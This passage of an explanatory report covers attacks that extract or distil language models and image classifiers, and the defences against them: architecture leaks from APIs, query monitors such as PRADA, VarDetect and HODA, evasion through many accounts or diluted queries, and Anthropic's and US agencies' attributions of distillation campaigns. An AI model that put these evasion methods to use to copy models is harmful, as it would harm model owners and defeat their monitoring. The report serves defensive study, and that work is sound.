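OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues had suggested removing logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, or refusing requests that combined it with log-probabilities, because the combination made the attack ten times cheaper. Each option limits honest customers, who use logit bias to control what the model writes. Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers might prefer to leave the leak unfixed, because customers can use it to check whether a provider has quietly changed the model.

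Providers took time to adopt these restrictions. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) still describes OpenAI's interface as offering logit bias and the log-probability of the most likely token. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by July 2026 most commercial providers had removed logit bias and were returning a log-probability only for the token the model generated.

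Ellis and colleagues then showed that even this reveals information about the architecture. Their attack, NightVision, estimates the model's width from log-probabilities collected for the same set of tokens under many prompts. It then estimates the number of layers and the total size from the time the model takes to begin answering. On 32 open models, the estimated width was off by 23% on average and exactly right for four. Given an accurate width, the estimates of layers and total size were off by about 53% for models with at least three billion parameters.

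The attack also needs more than 200 billion tokens. At an illustrative price of $1 per million tokens, that would cost over $200,000 for an approximate answer, whereas an exact one once cost $200 to $800. By that measure the interface changes worked well, but they can't hide everything. Ellis and colleagues also describe a method from 2026 that estimates a model's size from text alone by testing how many obscure facts it has memorised, which a provider could block only by making the model know less.

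### Is changing the architecture the best option?

The guide calls changing the architecture the best option for this goal, but almost no direct tests support the claim. Oliynyk and colleagues' table matching attacks with defences has two entries for such changes. One is Chabanne and colleagues' claim that added layers hinder extraction, which they didn't test against an attack. The other is a different team's speculation that a distilled model would not withstand copying. The table leaves out side-channel attacks, the main way to steal an architecture.

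The claim is best supported for models that customers run themselves. For these, Xu and colleagues' method puts the architecture out of the attacker's reach and also makes the model faster. It has been tried only on image classifiers, and Xu and colleagues expect it to have greater drawbacks when a model is already compact.

An owner who hosts a model on their own servers should first keep strangers off the machines and limit what the interface returns. Carlini and colleagues also proposed changing the model itself by padding its last layer with decoy dimensions, so that, for example, a model of width 768 appears to have a width of 1,024. But the decoy misleads only attackers who measure the width, while restricting the interface also withholds details that help to train a copy.

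None of these measures prevents an attacker from copying the model's behaviour, because the attacker can choose another architecture for the copy. Lin and colleagues say that their method doesn't stop query attacks and recommend adding query limits or a monitor. Knowing the architecture may not even help the attacker. Oliynyk and colleagues describe an attack on a malware detector in which a copy with the target's type of architecture matched the target less closely than a copy built from an unrelated, pretrained image network.

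## Can an owner detect extraction from the queries, and in time to stop it?

Copying a model's behaviour through an API usually takes many queries, and the owner sees all of them. A single query rarely reveals an attacker, so most monitors wait until a customer has sent a certain number and then test them together. Waiting makes the test more reliable but lets the attacker collect more answers.

### Distances between a customer's queries

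PRADA, an early monitor for neural networks, measures how far apart a customer's queries are. Distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018) expected the distances between an honest customer's queries to do the same. Many attackers instead start with a few genuine images and make more by altering each one by a fixed amount, so the distances cluster at a few values.

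For each customer, PRADA works as follows:

1. The target assigns the new query to a class. PRADA measures the distance from this query to each one in a comparison set of the customer's earlier queries in that class, and keeps the smallest distance. For images, this is the ordinary Euclidean distance between pixel values.
2. PRADA adds the smallest distance to a list D, which covers all classes.
3. If the distance exceeds a threshold for the class, the query joins the comparison set. The threshold is the mean of the distances recorded for that set minus one standard deviation, and it never falls. This step keeps near-duplicates out of the set and saves memory.
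4. Once D has more than 100 entries, PRADA drops those more than three standard deviations from the mean and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic W on the rest.
5. If W is below a limit δ, PRADA raises an alarm. Otherwise it repeats the test at the next query.

The statistic is

W = (Σ aᵢ x₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are constants derived from the normal distribution. W lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 1 when the distances form a bell curve. The owner chooses δ by running PRADA on honest traffic.

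Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA on two classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. With the detection threshold δ at 0.96, PRADA raised no false alarms on the digit classifier. It detected two image-altering attacks after 120 and 130 queries, soon after the attackers had used up their 100 genuine images. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack that begins with random noise.

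On the traffic signs, PRADA again raised no false alarms with δ at 0.87, but it missed one of the four attacks. Raising δ to 0.94 caught that attack after 440 queries but also set off many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached. The reported false positive rate of 0.1% at this setting excludes the car's queries.

These rates are also per chunk of 50 queries, not per customer. Each simulated customer sent 6,000 queries, or 120 chunks. At a middle setting, PRADA flagged 0.6% of chunks, an average of 0.7 per customer, although most of the alarms may come from a few customers.

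SEAT, which Zhang, Chen and Wagner proposed in 2021, looks for pairs of similar queries. Its encoder, a network that turns each image into a list of numbers, places a picture and a slightly altered version of it close together. Zhao and colleagues explain that the encoder learns this through adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images. Many close pairs suggest that a customer is repeatedly altering the same few pictures.

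PRADA and SEAT both have trouble detecting attackers who send ordinary photographs. *D-ADD* (2025) found PRADA insensitive to Knockoff nets, an attack that queries the target with public pictures, and judged PRADA unsuitable for attacks that generate all their own queries. *HODA* (Sadeghzadeh, Sobhanian and colleagues, 2021) explains that SEAT fails because natural photographs rarely resemble one another closely enough to form pairs.

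### Distance from normal inputs

VarDetect, from *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2021), compares a customer's queries with the owner's training data. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from that list. The network learns to put the training images and noisy versions of them in separate regions of the compressed space, so the owner needs no examples of real attacks to train it.

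VarDetect keeps each customer's latest 100 queries and measures how far they are, as a group, from the training images. The measure is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two sets X and Y, its square is

MMD² = (average similarity within X) + (average similarity within Y) − 2 × (average similarity between X and Y)

If both sets come from the same source, items from different sets are about as similar as items from the same set, so the discrepancy is close to zero. VarDetect raises an alarm when the discrepancy exceeds a threshold.

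Pal and colleagues tested VarDetect on pictures of clothing, house numbers and traffic signs. The simulated attackers sent random noise, altered genuine images or unrelated photographs. With the threshold at 0.5, VarDetect raised an alarm for every attacker and for none of the honest customers, some of whom sent images from related classes that the target model had never seen. The results show only whether each type of customer triggered an alarm, so they don't provide a false positive rate.

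HODA measures how hard a query is for the target to learn. The owner saves snapshots of the target during training and later runs every query through them. The earlier the snapshots settle on a label, correct or not, the easier the query. If five snapshots label a picture "deer, horse, horse, horse, horse", it is easy. If they label it "frog, cat, frog, dog, cat", it is hard because the label keeps changing until the last snapshot.

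HODA detects extraction by checking how hard a customer's queries are to classify, since most normal inputs are easy and very few attack queries are. It counts the queries at each level of hardness and compares those counts with the usual pattern for normal inputs. The distance between the two is one minus their correlation. HODA raises an alarm when this distance exceeds the largest that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found among 40,000 random sequences of normal inputs.

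They then compared HODA with PRADA and VarDetect on a CIFAR-10 classifier, simulating 10,000 honest customers and 10,000 attackers for each attack. Two attacks altered genuine images, and two were versions of Knockoff nets that used images from other datasets.

| Monitor | Queries seen | Honest customers flagged | Altered images detected | CIFAR-100 pictures detected | TinyImageNet pictures detected |
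|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0.01% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 0.05% | 94–97% | 4.4% | 1.6% |
| VarDetect | 100 | 0.15% | 100% | 0.7% | 16.6% |
| VarDetect | 500 | 0.13% | 100% | 73.8% | 100% |
| HODA, 5 snapshots | 100 | 0.01% | 100% | 93.8% | 93.9% |
| HODA, 11 snapshots | 100 | 0.02% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

PRADA misses the attacks that matter most to an owner worried about a rival product, which are those that query the model with pictures from other collections. When the model returned full probabilities and the attacker made 50,000 queries, these attacks produced copies with 79% to 80% accuracy, compared with 41% to 43% for attacks that used altered images.

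This comparison comes from the paper that introduced HODA, and its honest customers sent images from the same collection as the target's training data. Real customers are less uniform. HODA also needs snapshots saved during training, and an owner who did not save them would have to train the model again. Each query then passes through 5 or 11 models, which can run in parallel. The extra computation may be acceptable for a small classifier, but it would be a heavy burden for a large language model.

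VarDetect and HODA both rely on attackers sending unfamiliar inputs. In the attack by Jagielski and colleagues that needed only about 250 labelled images, the attacker had a large supply of genuine CIFAR-10 pictures, so the queries would probably not have triggered either monitor.

### Monitoring language model traffic

Monitors built for images don't transfer well to text. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, ran PRADA on text queries using its original rules. It flagged 51.6% of honest customers and 49.0% of attackers, so its alarms didn't help identify attackers. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest customers and 15.0% of attackers.

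Their own detector also uses MMD, but applies it to the meaning of the queries. A sentence encoder turns each prompt into a list of numbers, and the detector compares a window of 1,500 recent prompts with samples of past honest traffic. The window may come from one account, a group of accounts or the whole service. The owner can set the alarm threshold without any examples of attacks, by comparing many pairs of honest samples and taking the 95th percentile of their scores.

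Liu, Guo and Dong tested the detector on 14 combinations of attack queries and honest queries. The attack queries included medical questions, questions built from templates and text taken from Wikipedia. The detector flagged 0.3% of honest windows and every window that contained only attack queries. In mixed windows, detection depended on the attacker's share:

| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows detected |
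|---|---|
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

An older method, which measures how far the queries lie from the average honest query, did better at the 5% level, with 70.5%. But it flagged 14.2% of honest windows, compared with 0.3%, and on a busy service that many false alarms could lead people to ignore them all.

A shorter window allows an earlier decision but misses more attacks that are mixed with ordinary queries. In tests on five of the combinations, windows of 100 prompts detected only 4.8% of attacks when attack queries made up a tenth of the traffic, while windows of 1,500 detected 93.6%. An account that sent only attack queries was detectable even in the short window.

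The detector also depends on records of past traffic that contain no attack queries. If an unnoticed attack makes up 5% of those records, the detector treats it as normal. When tested this way, it flagged 62.7% of honest windows but only 0.3% of new windows with the same 5% share of attack queries. A slow attack that begins before the owner sets up the detector could therefore make the detector useless.

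The honest traffic in most of these tests came from a single task, such as judging film reviews. Wikipedia text is easier to notice there than among prompts to a general-purpose assistant. Liu, Guo and Dong acknowledge that they did not cover the full range of production traffic. They also found that diluted Wikipedia text was harder to detect than diluted templates, because it is closer in meaning to honest queries.

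### How early is early enough?

The image monitors need few queries to reach a decision. PRADA stopped one attack on the digit classifier after 120 queries, while the attacker needed 102,400 to make a copy matching the target on 95.1% of test images. HODA reaches a decision after the first 100 queries of a 50,000-query attack. In both cases, the attacker has received at most 0.2% of the planned answers.

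A very short attack, such as the three-query example, ends before PRADA, VarDetect or HODA begins testing.

For longer attacks, it matters what the attacker can build from the answers received before the alarm. To test this, Pal and colleagues gave attackers a budget of 100,000 queries, blocked each attacker when VarDetect raised an alarm, and measured the accuracy of the resulting copies.

| Target's task | Random noise: without → with VarDetect | Altered genuine images: without → with | Unrelated photographs: without → with |
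|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | 25.3% → 7.6% | 84.7% → 75.5% | 81.1% → 12.2% |
| Traffic signs | 69.1% → 5.2% | 90.4% → 54.1% | 94.0% → 6.7% |
| House numbers | 50.7% → 14.6% | 71.1% → 41.4% | 92.6% → 15.7% |

Blocking ruined the copies made from unrelated photographs. It was much less effective against attackers who altered genuine images, probably because even a small number of genuine images is very useful for training a copy. On the clothing classifier, the blocked attacker still had a copy with 75.5% accuracy. That copy was almost as useful for preparing further attacks as one made without interruption. Of the adversarial examples built on it, 63.1% fooled the target, compared with 68.7% for the uninterrupted copy.

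This experiment used a threshold of 0.25, stricter than the 0.5 that had flagged no honest customers. In the earlier test, a threshold of 0.25 also flagged honest customers with unfamiliar classes on two of the three datasets. The protection in the table would therefore come with more false alarms than the detection results suggest.

These experiments also assume that the owner acts at once. If an attacker sends ten queries a second and an employee takes an hour to review the alarm, the attacker receives another 36,000 answers. An automatic response avoids the delay but also affects honest customers when the alarm is false. Juuti and colleagues suggest either blocking the account or returning the second or third most likely class instead of the first, so that the attacker trains on wrong answers without noticing.

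### One attacker with many accounts

PRADA, VarDetect and HODA all keep a separate record for each customer, and Juuti and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with enough accounts can get around PRADA. Suppose a useful copy takes 100,000 queries and a monitor reaches a decision after 1,000 queries from one account. Suppose also that the monitor never makes a mistake and the owner closes an account as soon as the monitor flags it.

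| How the attacker sends the queries | When the monitor reacts | Answers the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 account | After 1,000 queries | 1,000 (1%) |
| From 100 accounts, 1,000 queries each | At each account's last query | 100,000 (100%) |
| From 20,000 accounts, 5 queries each | Never | 100,000 (100%) |
| From 20,000 accounts that the owner treats as one customer | After 1,000 queries in total | 1,000 (1%) |

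A monitor that judges each account separately protects the model only if the owner can tell which accounts belong to the same attacker. Suppose the monitor decides after 1,000 queries and the attacker plans to send 100,000. With one account, the attacker loses 99% of the data, but 101 accounts are enough to keep each one below 1,000 queries. With 20,000 accounts, each sends only five. A faster monitor only raises the number of accounts needed. HODA decides after 100 queries, so an attacker planning 50,000 queries would need just over 500 accounts to keep each one below that limit.

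Monitoring all traffic as one stream avoids this problem but dilutes the attacker's queries. If honest customers send 9.9 million queries during the attack, the attacker's 100,000 make up 1% of the traffic. The detector by Liu, Guo and Dong missed four in ten windows even when the attacker's share was 5%.

An attacker can also hide within one account by mixing in harmless queries, though this requires many more queries. Juuti and colleagues estimated that evading PRADA would take at least three to ten extra queries for every useful one, and several simple ways of producing them failed. VarDetect usually caught attackers when 15% of their queries were malicious but missed them at 5%, when an attacker needs 20 queries to get one useful answer. HODA had trouble only with Knockoff nets on CIFAR-10, when nine out of ten queries were harmless. In Liu, Guo and Dong's test of adaptive attackers on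 a text classifier, choosing less conspicuous queries lowered detection at the 5% level from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but it also cut the copy's accuracy from 76.4% to about 67%.

Some monitors try to link accounts by their queries. *FDINet* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2023) measures how far the target model's internal response to a query lies from its response to typical training images. Accounts that follow the same attack strategy show similar deviations, and FDINet used this to identify cooperating accounts with more than 91% accuracy on image classifiers. It raised an alarm on traffic signs after only 50 queries, but that is still ten times as many as each account sends in the 20,000-account example. It might also flag honest customers who send similar unusual images as cooperating attackers.

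Another approach is to judge each query alone, so that splitting the attack makes no difference. *SAME* (2023) hides part of an image, has a network trained on the owner's data fill in the gap, and uses the result in an anomaly score. Pal and colleagues avoided judging single queries because, they argue, honest customers also send odd inputs now and then, and an alarm for each one would overwhelm a security team.

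### Google's account of attacks on Gemini

Companies publish much less about their monitors than researchers do. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (12 February 2026) reports that Google found and disrupted frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world. Google had not seen the government-backed hacking groups it tracks attack its leading models directly.

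The main case is the campaign mentioned earlier, which used more than 100,000 prompts to try to make Gemini reveal its reasoning. Gemini normally shows users only a summary of that reasoning. Google inferred from the breadth of the questions that the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says its systems recognised the attack "in real time", reduced the risk and protected the internal reasoning.

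This shows that a provider can notice extraction while it is happening. Anthropic also reported noticing a campaign by the Chinese developer MiniMax while it was still active. But "real time" doesn't specify how long detection took. Google doesn't say how many prompts Gemini answered before the systems recognised the campaign, how many accounts were involved or how often the same systems flag honest customers. It also doesn't say whether the attackers kept the ordinary answers, which could also help to train a copy. The 100,000 prompts that Google linked to the campaign could include many that arrived after the defence had taken effect.

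Google also did more than block accounts. It mentions real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", meaning they make the copy worse. An automatic defence like this may be more useful than an alarm alone, because it can start before anyone decides whether to close an account.

### What observation alone can't guarantee

Theoretical work also gives reason to doubt that monitors will ever catch every attack. In 2021, Ran Canetti and Ari Karchmer introduced covert learning, in which a learner gets answers through an intermediary who reads everything but can't work out what the learner is finding out. The learner uses a secret key to choose queries that look random to anyone without it, then uses the same key to extract the wanted information from the answers.

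Karchmer later applied this idea to model extraction, covering any defence meant to recognise attackers from the distribution of their queries. Such a defence should let honest customers use the model freely and stop anyone who would otherwise reconstruct it. Karchmer proved that no efficient defence of this kind can do both for models that a moderate-sized decision tree can represent. A decision tree classifies an input by applying a series of simple tests, and "efficient" means that the computing time doesn't increase drastically as the problem grows.

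The proof assumes that a problem called learning parity with noise is hard. The problem is to find a secret string of zeros and ones from a set of clues. Each clue is a list of positions in the string, along with whether those positions contain an odd or even number of ones. Anyone can find the string by solving linear equations if every clue is correct, much as the attacker did in the three-query example, but nobody knows a fast method when a fraction of the clues is wrong. Cryptographers widely believe that none exists, though they haven't proved it. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) describes a variant of covert learning that needs no such assumption because the learner can query several servers instead of one.

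The theorem implies that, at least for the models it covers, an owner can't prove that a monitor of this kind will stop every efficient attacker while serving honest customers. Monitors may still detect the attacks people actually use, and the theorem doesn't affect the detection rates above.

The theorem is also little help in attacking a large neural network, because it concerns simple models whose honest inputs follow a simple random pattern, such as a series of coin flips. Queries that look like coin flips would be conspicuous among photographs or questions to a chatbot. To extract a language model this way, an attacker would need prompts that look ordinary but still carry the hidden structure, and the theorem doesn't provide them. An attack that is efficient in theory may also need more queries than anyone could make in practice.

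Even a perfect monitor would only limit attackers to the kinds of queries that honest customers send. That would protect a model only if the answers to those queries revealed too little to copy it. A language model's answers probably reveal enough, because customers routinely ask for long, detailed ones.

The theorem doesn't cover defences that alter the answers or use evidence from outside the queries. Liu, Guo and Dong used only the text of the prompts, and they point out that a real service could also use timestamps, account details and rate limits.

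## How can an owner find out who is behind the queries?

An attacker with thousands of accounts can keep the activity on each one too low for a monitor to notice. Monitors mostly help an owner judge whether requests look like extraction. To stop such an attacker, the owner also has to find out which accounts act together and which organisation runs them.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that tells Claude, the company's language model, to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. One such request is harmless. When tens of thousands of variations arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, they look like extraction, but the owner still doesn't know who sent them.

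### Which accounts act together?

Accounts controlled by the same person or group tend to share things that unrelated accounts don't, such as a payment card, a daily schedule or the wording of their prompts. Anthropic linked one group of accounts through identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It concluded that the attacker was spreading requests across accounts to get more answers, avoid interruptions and escape notice.

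Each of these clues can have an innocent explanation. A company may pay for all its employees' accounts with one card, and a class of students may start the same assignment at the same hour. An owner therefore needs several clues that point to the same operator. An attacker can make these harder to find by varying the accounts. In another campaign, the attacker used hundreds of accounts of different types, and Anthropic found the coordination harder to detect.

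Resellers are a bigger problem, because linking their accounts identifies the reseller but not its customers. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so developers there go through proxy services, which open accounts in bulk and resell access. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

### How Anthropic traced three campaigns

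On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of about 670 per account. The detector by Liu, Guo and Dong examines 1,500 prompts at a time, so an average account would not provide enough prompts for one check.

| Developer | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence for the attribution |
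|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe replies to political questions | Request metadata led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision | Request metadata matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata and infrastructure; timing matched the public product roadmap |

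Request metadata is the information that accompanies a prompt, such as the time and details of the software that sent it. Anthropic also compared IP addresses, the numbers that identify network connections. In some cases, other companies told Anthropic they had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. An IP address is weak evidence by itself, because a proxy replaces the customer's address with its own. Reports from other companies help because an attacker who hides well on one service may be careless on another.

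Metadata that leads to a named employee is much stronger evidence than a matching roadmap, since many developers work on coding at the same time. But Anthropic describes the types of evidence without publishing the records, so outsiders can't check the attribution it makes with "high confidence". An employee's involvement also doesn't prove that the company's leaders approved. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the DeepSeek activity was probably the work of a small team, unknown to much of DeepSeek's model-training organisation.

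Anthropic noticed the MiniMax campaign while it was still active, before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the campaign's 13 million exchanges came before it noticed.

### Seven developers by September

Anthropic reported more campaigns in the following months. In June, it told US senators that the laboratory behind Alibaba's Qwen models had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five.

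| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |

The Alibaba total is about five times the figure in the June letter, although the periods overlap. Anthropic may have linked more accounts to Alibaba after writing the letter, or the traffic may have grown. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Each request contained the same prompt, which made Claude write out its reasoning. A repeated prompt helps an owner recognise requests from the same source, even when the accounts have nothing else in common.

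One of Alibaba's two main pools contained nearly 5,000 accounts, which used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and proxies that route traffic through household internet connections. Each of these removes a clue that links accounts. Some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an owner who attributed every request from those accounts to Alibaba would have been wrong.

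It is also harder to identify who is behind the queries when a company forwards requests from its own customers. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had both secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot passed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, it sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Most of these accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan.

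Real people wrote those requests for their own purposes, so the wording would probably look normal to a monitor. The wording could also point to the wrong organisation. One request that DeepSeek forwarded came from an employee of a Chinese technology company who was analysing internal documents. An investigator who read only the text might have suspected that company of running the account.

Xiaomi, which makes phones as well as AI models, saved its users' conversations and replayed them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one of its models partly to collect such conversations.

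The other two companies show how an attacker can avoid opening suspicious accounts. SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, whose sources included apps and routing services that had logged their users' exchanges. MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. Anthropic concluded that the service was meant to collect exchanges for training, because it offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own.

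### The US government's attribution

On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory on Chinese developers' large-scale distillation of American models. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.AI and StepFun, and says they extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models from at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies sent requests directly, through cloud providers, through services that hide customers' metadata, and through proxies known as "transfer stations". They also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

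The advisory links target models to specific copies. It says that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It also says that MiniMax used several Claude and Gemini models for its M2, and that StepFun used Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4's coding.

Some of the advisory's details are hard to accept as written. It says DeepSeek distilled twelve listed models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out after mid-2025. R1 itself came out in early 2025. Later updates to DeepSeek's models might explain the mismatch, but the advisory doesn't mention any. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI publishes for anyone to use.

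The agencies don't explain how they traced the DeepSeek and Moonshot campaigns. Five of the six companies they name also appear in Anthropic's disclosures, which makes the accusations more credible. But the agencies could have relied partly on information from Anthropic and other American developers, so the overlap may not be independent confirmation.

### Marks that differ between customers

Account records can't identify a company that buys its training data from a reseller. An owner could instead put a different mark in each customer's answers and look for those marks in a suspect copy. Lederer and colleagues describe a similar way to find out which recipient leaked a model.

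A text watermark could serve as the mark. Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work* explains that a secret key and the recent text together determine which possible next words count as matches. The model favours those words, and a detector with the same key later counts them. In the article's illustration, 7 of 8 swappable words match in watermarked text, compared with 4 of 8 in ordinary text.

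If every customer had a separate key and a copy's text often matched one of them, that would suggest that the customer's answers had helped to train the copy. This works only if the pattern survives training. The detector also needs much more than eight words. If each word has a 50% chance of matching an unrelated key, at least 7 of 8 words will match that key about 3.5% of the time, so an owner who tests 24,000 keys can expect about 840 false matches.

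Longer texts solve this problem. If 600 of 1,000 words match, the excess over chance, in standard deviations, is

z = (600 − 500) / √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 6.3

The chance that an unrelated key would produce this many matches is about one in seven billion. Across 24,000 keys, the chance that any unrelated key would do so is about three in a million.

A more serious problem with customer-specific marks is that an attacker with 24,000 accounts would train the copy on answers with 24,000 different marks, each too rare to leave much of a pattern. The owner could give linked accounts the same mark, but only after linking them, which would have to happen before the answers are sent. Customer-specific marks can therefore supplement account linking but not replace it.

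A match also identifies the customer whose answers reached the copy, but not who passed them on. The customer may have used an app that secretly sold its logs, or had an API key stolen. The owner should investigate that customer's connections rather than ban the customer at once, which could punish a victim.

### Replies from the accused

Chinese officials rejected the American accusations. In ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress in AI to "high-level technological self-reliance". DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Alibaba had also not responded in June, when Chen and Zhang asked about Anthropic's letter for *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of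 a SenseTime research institute, who saw the allegations as an attempt to hold back China's technological progress.

China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It accused the United States of double standards because some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. It also promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

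The ministry is right that distillation is common. But the Chinese models it mentions are open, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the use of their models' answers to build competing ones. The statement also does not answer Anthropic's most specific allegations, which are about fake accounts and stolen payment cards.

Chinese officials were a little more flexible in private. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes talks in Chengdu in July at which US officials warned that collecting answers could in some cases amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against such theft but made no concrete commitments.

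### How much did the copying help?

Even a correct attribution doesn't show how much a company gained from the queries. The joint advisory calls distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' model development. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

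Lambert used the February figures to estimate the possible benefit. If each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax would together have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That could noticeably improve the later stages of a model's training. One such stage for Olmo 3, an open American model, used 20 billion. Lambert thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would make a negligible difference.

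The September figures weaken that last argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times its February total, and Alibaba's 151 million would come to at least 1.5 trillion tokens at the same assumed lengths. However, many exchanges never became training examples. Zhipu, for instance, used most of its exchanges to clean up data it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help with its own research.

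Lambert's other objections don't depend on volume. Answers from a stronger model sometimes make the copy worse, so using them well takes research. The best models also need large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores. The model must produce those attempts itself, so a developer can't use Claude's answers instead. Lambert concluded that distillation was useful to Chinese developers but not crucial.

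Query volume can also understate the threat, because a small set of answers can be valuable. The Reuters investigation describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected, but it gives no figures. Anthropic also has a stake in the question, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that Chinese progress would look less impressive if people knew how much of it came from American models.

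The direct test of how much distillation helped the accused companies would be to train the same model with and without the collected answers. Only those companies could do this with their own models. On the present evidence, distillation probably gave them useful shortcuts in areas such as coding and tool use, but it has not been shown to be the main cause of their progress.

### What can an owner do with a name?

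An owner who knows which accounts belong together can close them all at once. Anthropic says it tries to trace suspicious proxy accounts to an organisation before acting, instead of banning them one by one. This gives the attacker less warning, but it also lets the attacker keep collecting answers during the investigation. At the peak of the Alibaba campaign, each extra day would have given the attacker nearly 3 million more answers.

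Bans have so far worked only briefly. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Anthropic now requires some suspicious users to verify their identity. This should make replacement accounts more expensive, although proxy services already use false identities.

Public accusations haven't stopped the campaigns either. Anthropic named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February and counted far more exchanges from both that summer. Better detection may account for some of the increase, but neither company had stopped. Exposure can still hurt a listed company's share price. Alibaba's shares fell 4.8% in Hong Kong after Anthropic's accusation, according to *Alibaba Accused of AI Model Theft by Anthropic, Shares Drop* (2026).

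A government can impose penalties that a private company can't, but only if it can name the offender. By June, the US Senate was considering a blacklist of Chinese companies that illegally accessed American AI to build rival products, and the House was discussing similar proposals. ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems* reports that the Trump administration was also exploring ways to hold foreign companies accountable and planned to share information about attacks with American developers.

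Legal claims are difficult because distillation itself is not illegal. An owner would probably have to rely on broken terms of service, fraud or theft of intellectual property. A company that paid for access with stolen cards is more exposed to such a claim than one that bought conversation logs, because the buyer of the logs may never have accepted the owner's terms.

Those logs are also the hardest source to cut off. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, suggests that direct attacks may be simple enough to stop, but calls purchased conversations "an elusive vector". Alibaba's second pool of accounts suggests that direct attacks are harder to stop than this. The point about purchased conversations is convincing, because a buyer like SenseTime needs no account that the owner could close. The owner can try to shut down the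 reseller, but the buyer keeps the conversations it has already paid for.

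## How can an owner prove that another model is a copy?

If a developer trains a model on purchased conversations and releases it, the target's owner can query that model and look for a watermark or fingerprint that links the two.

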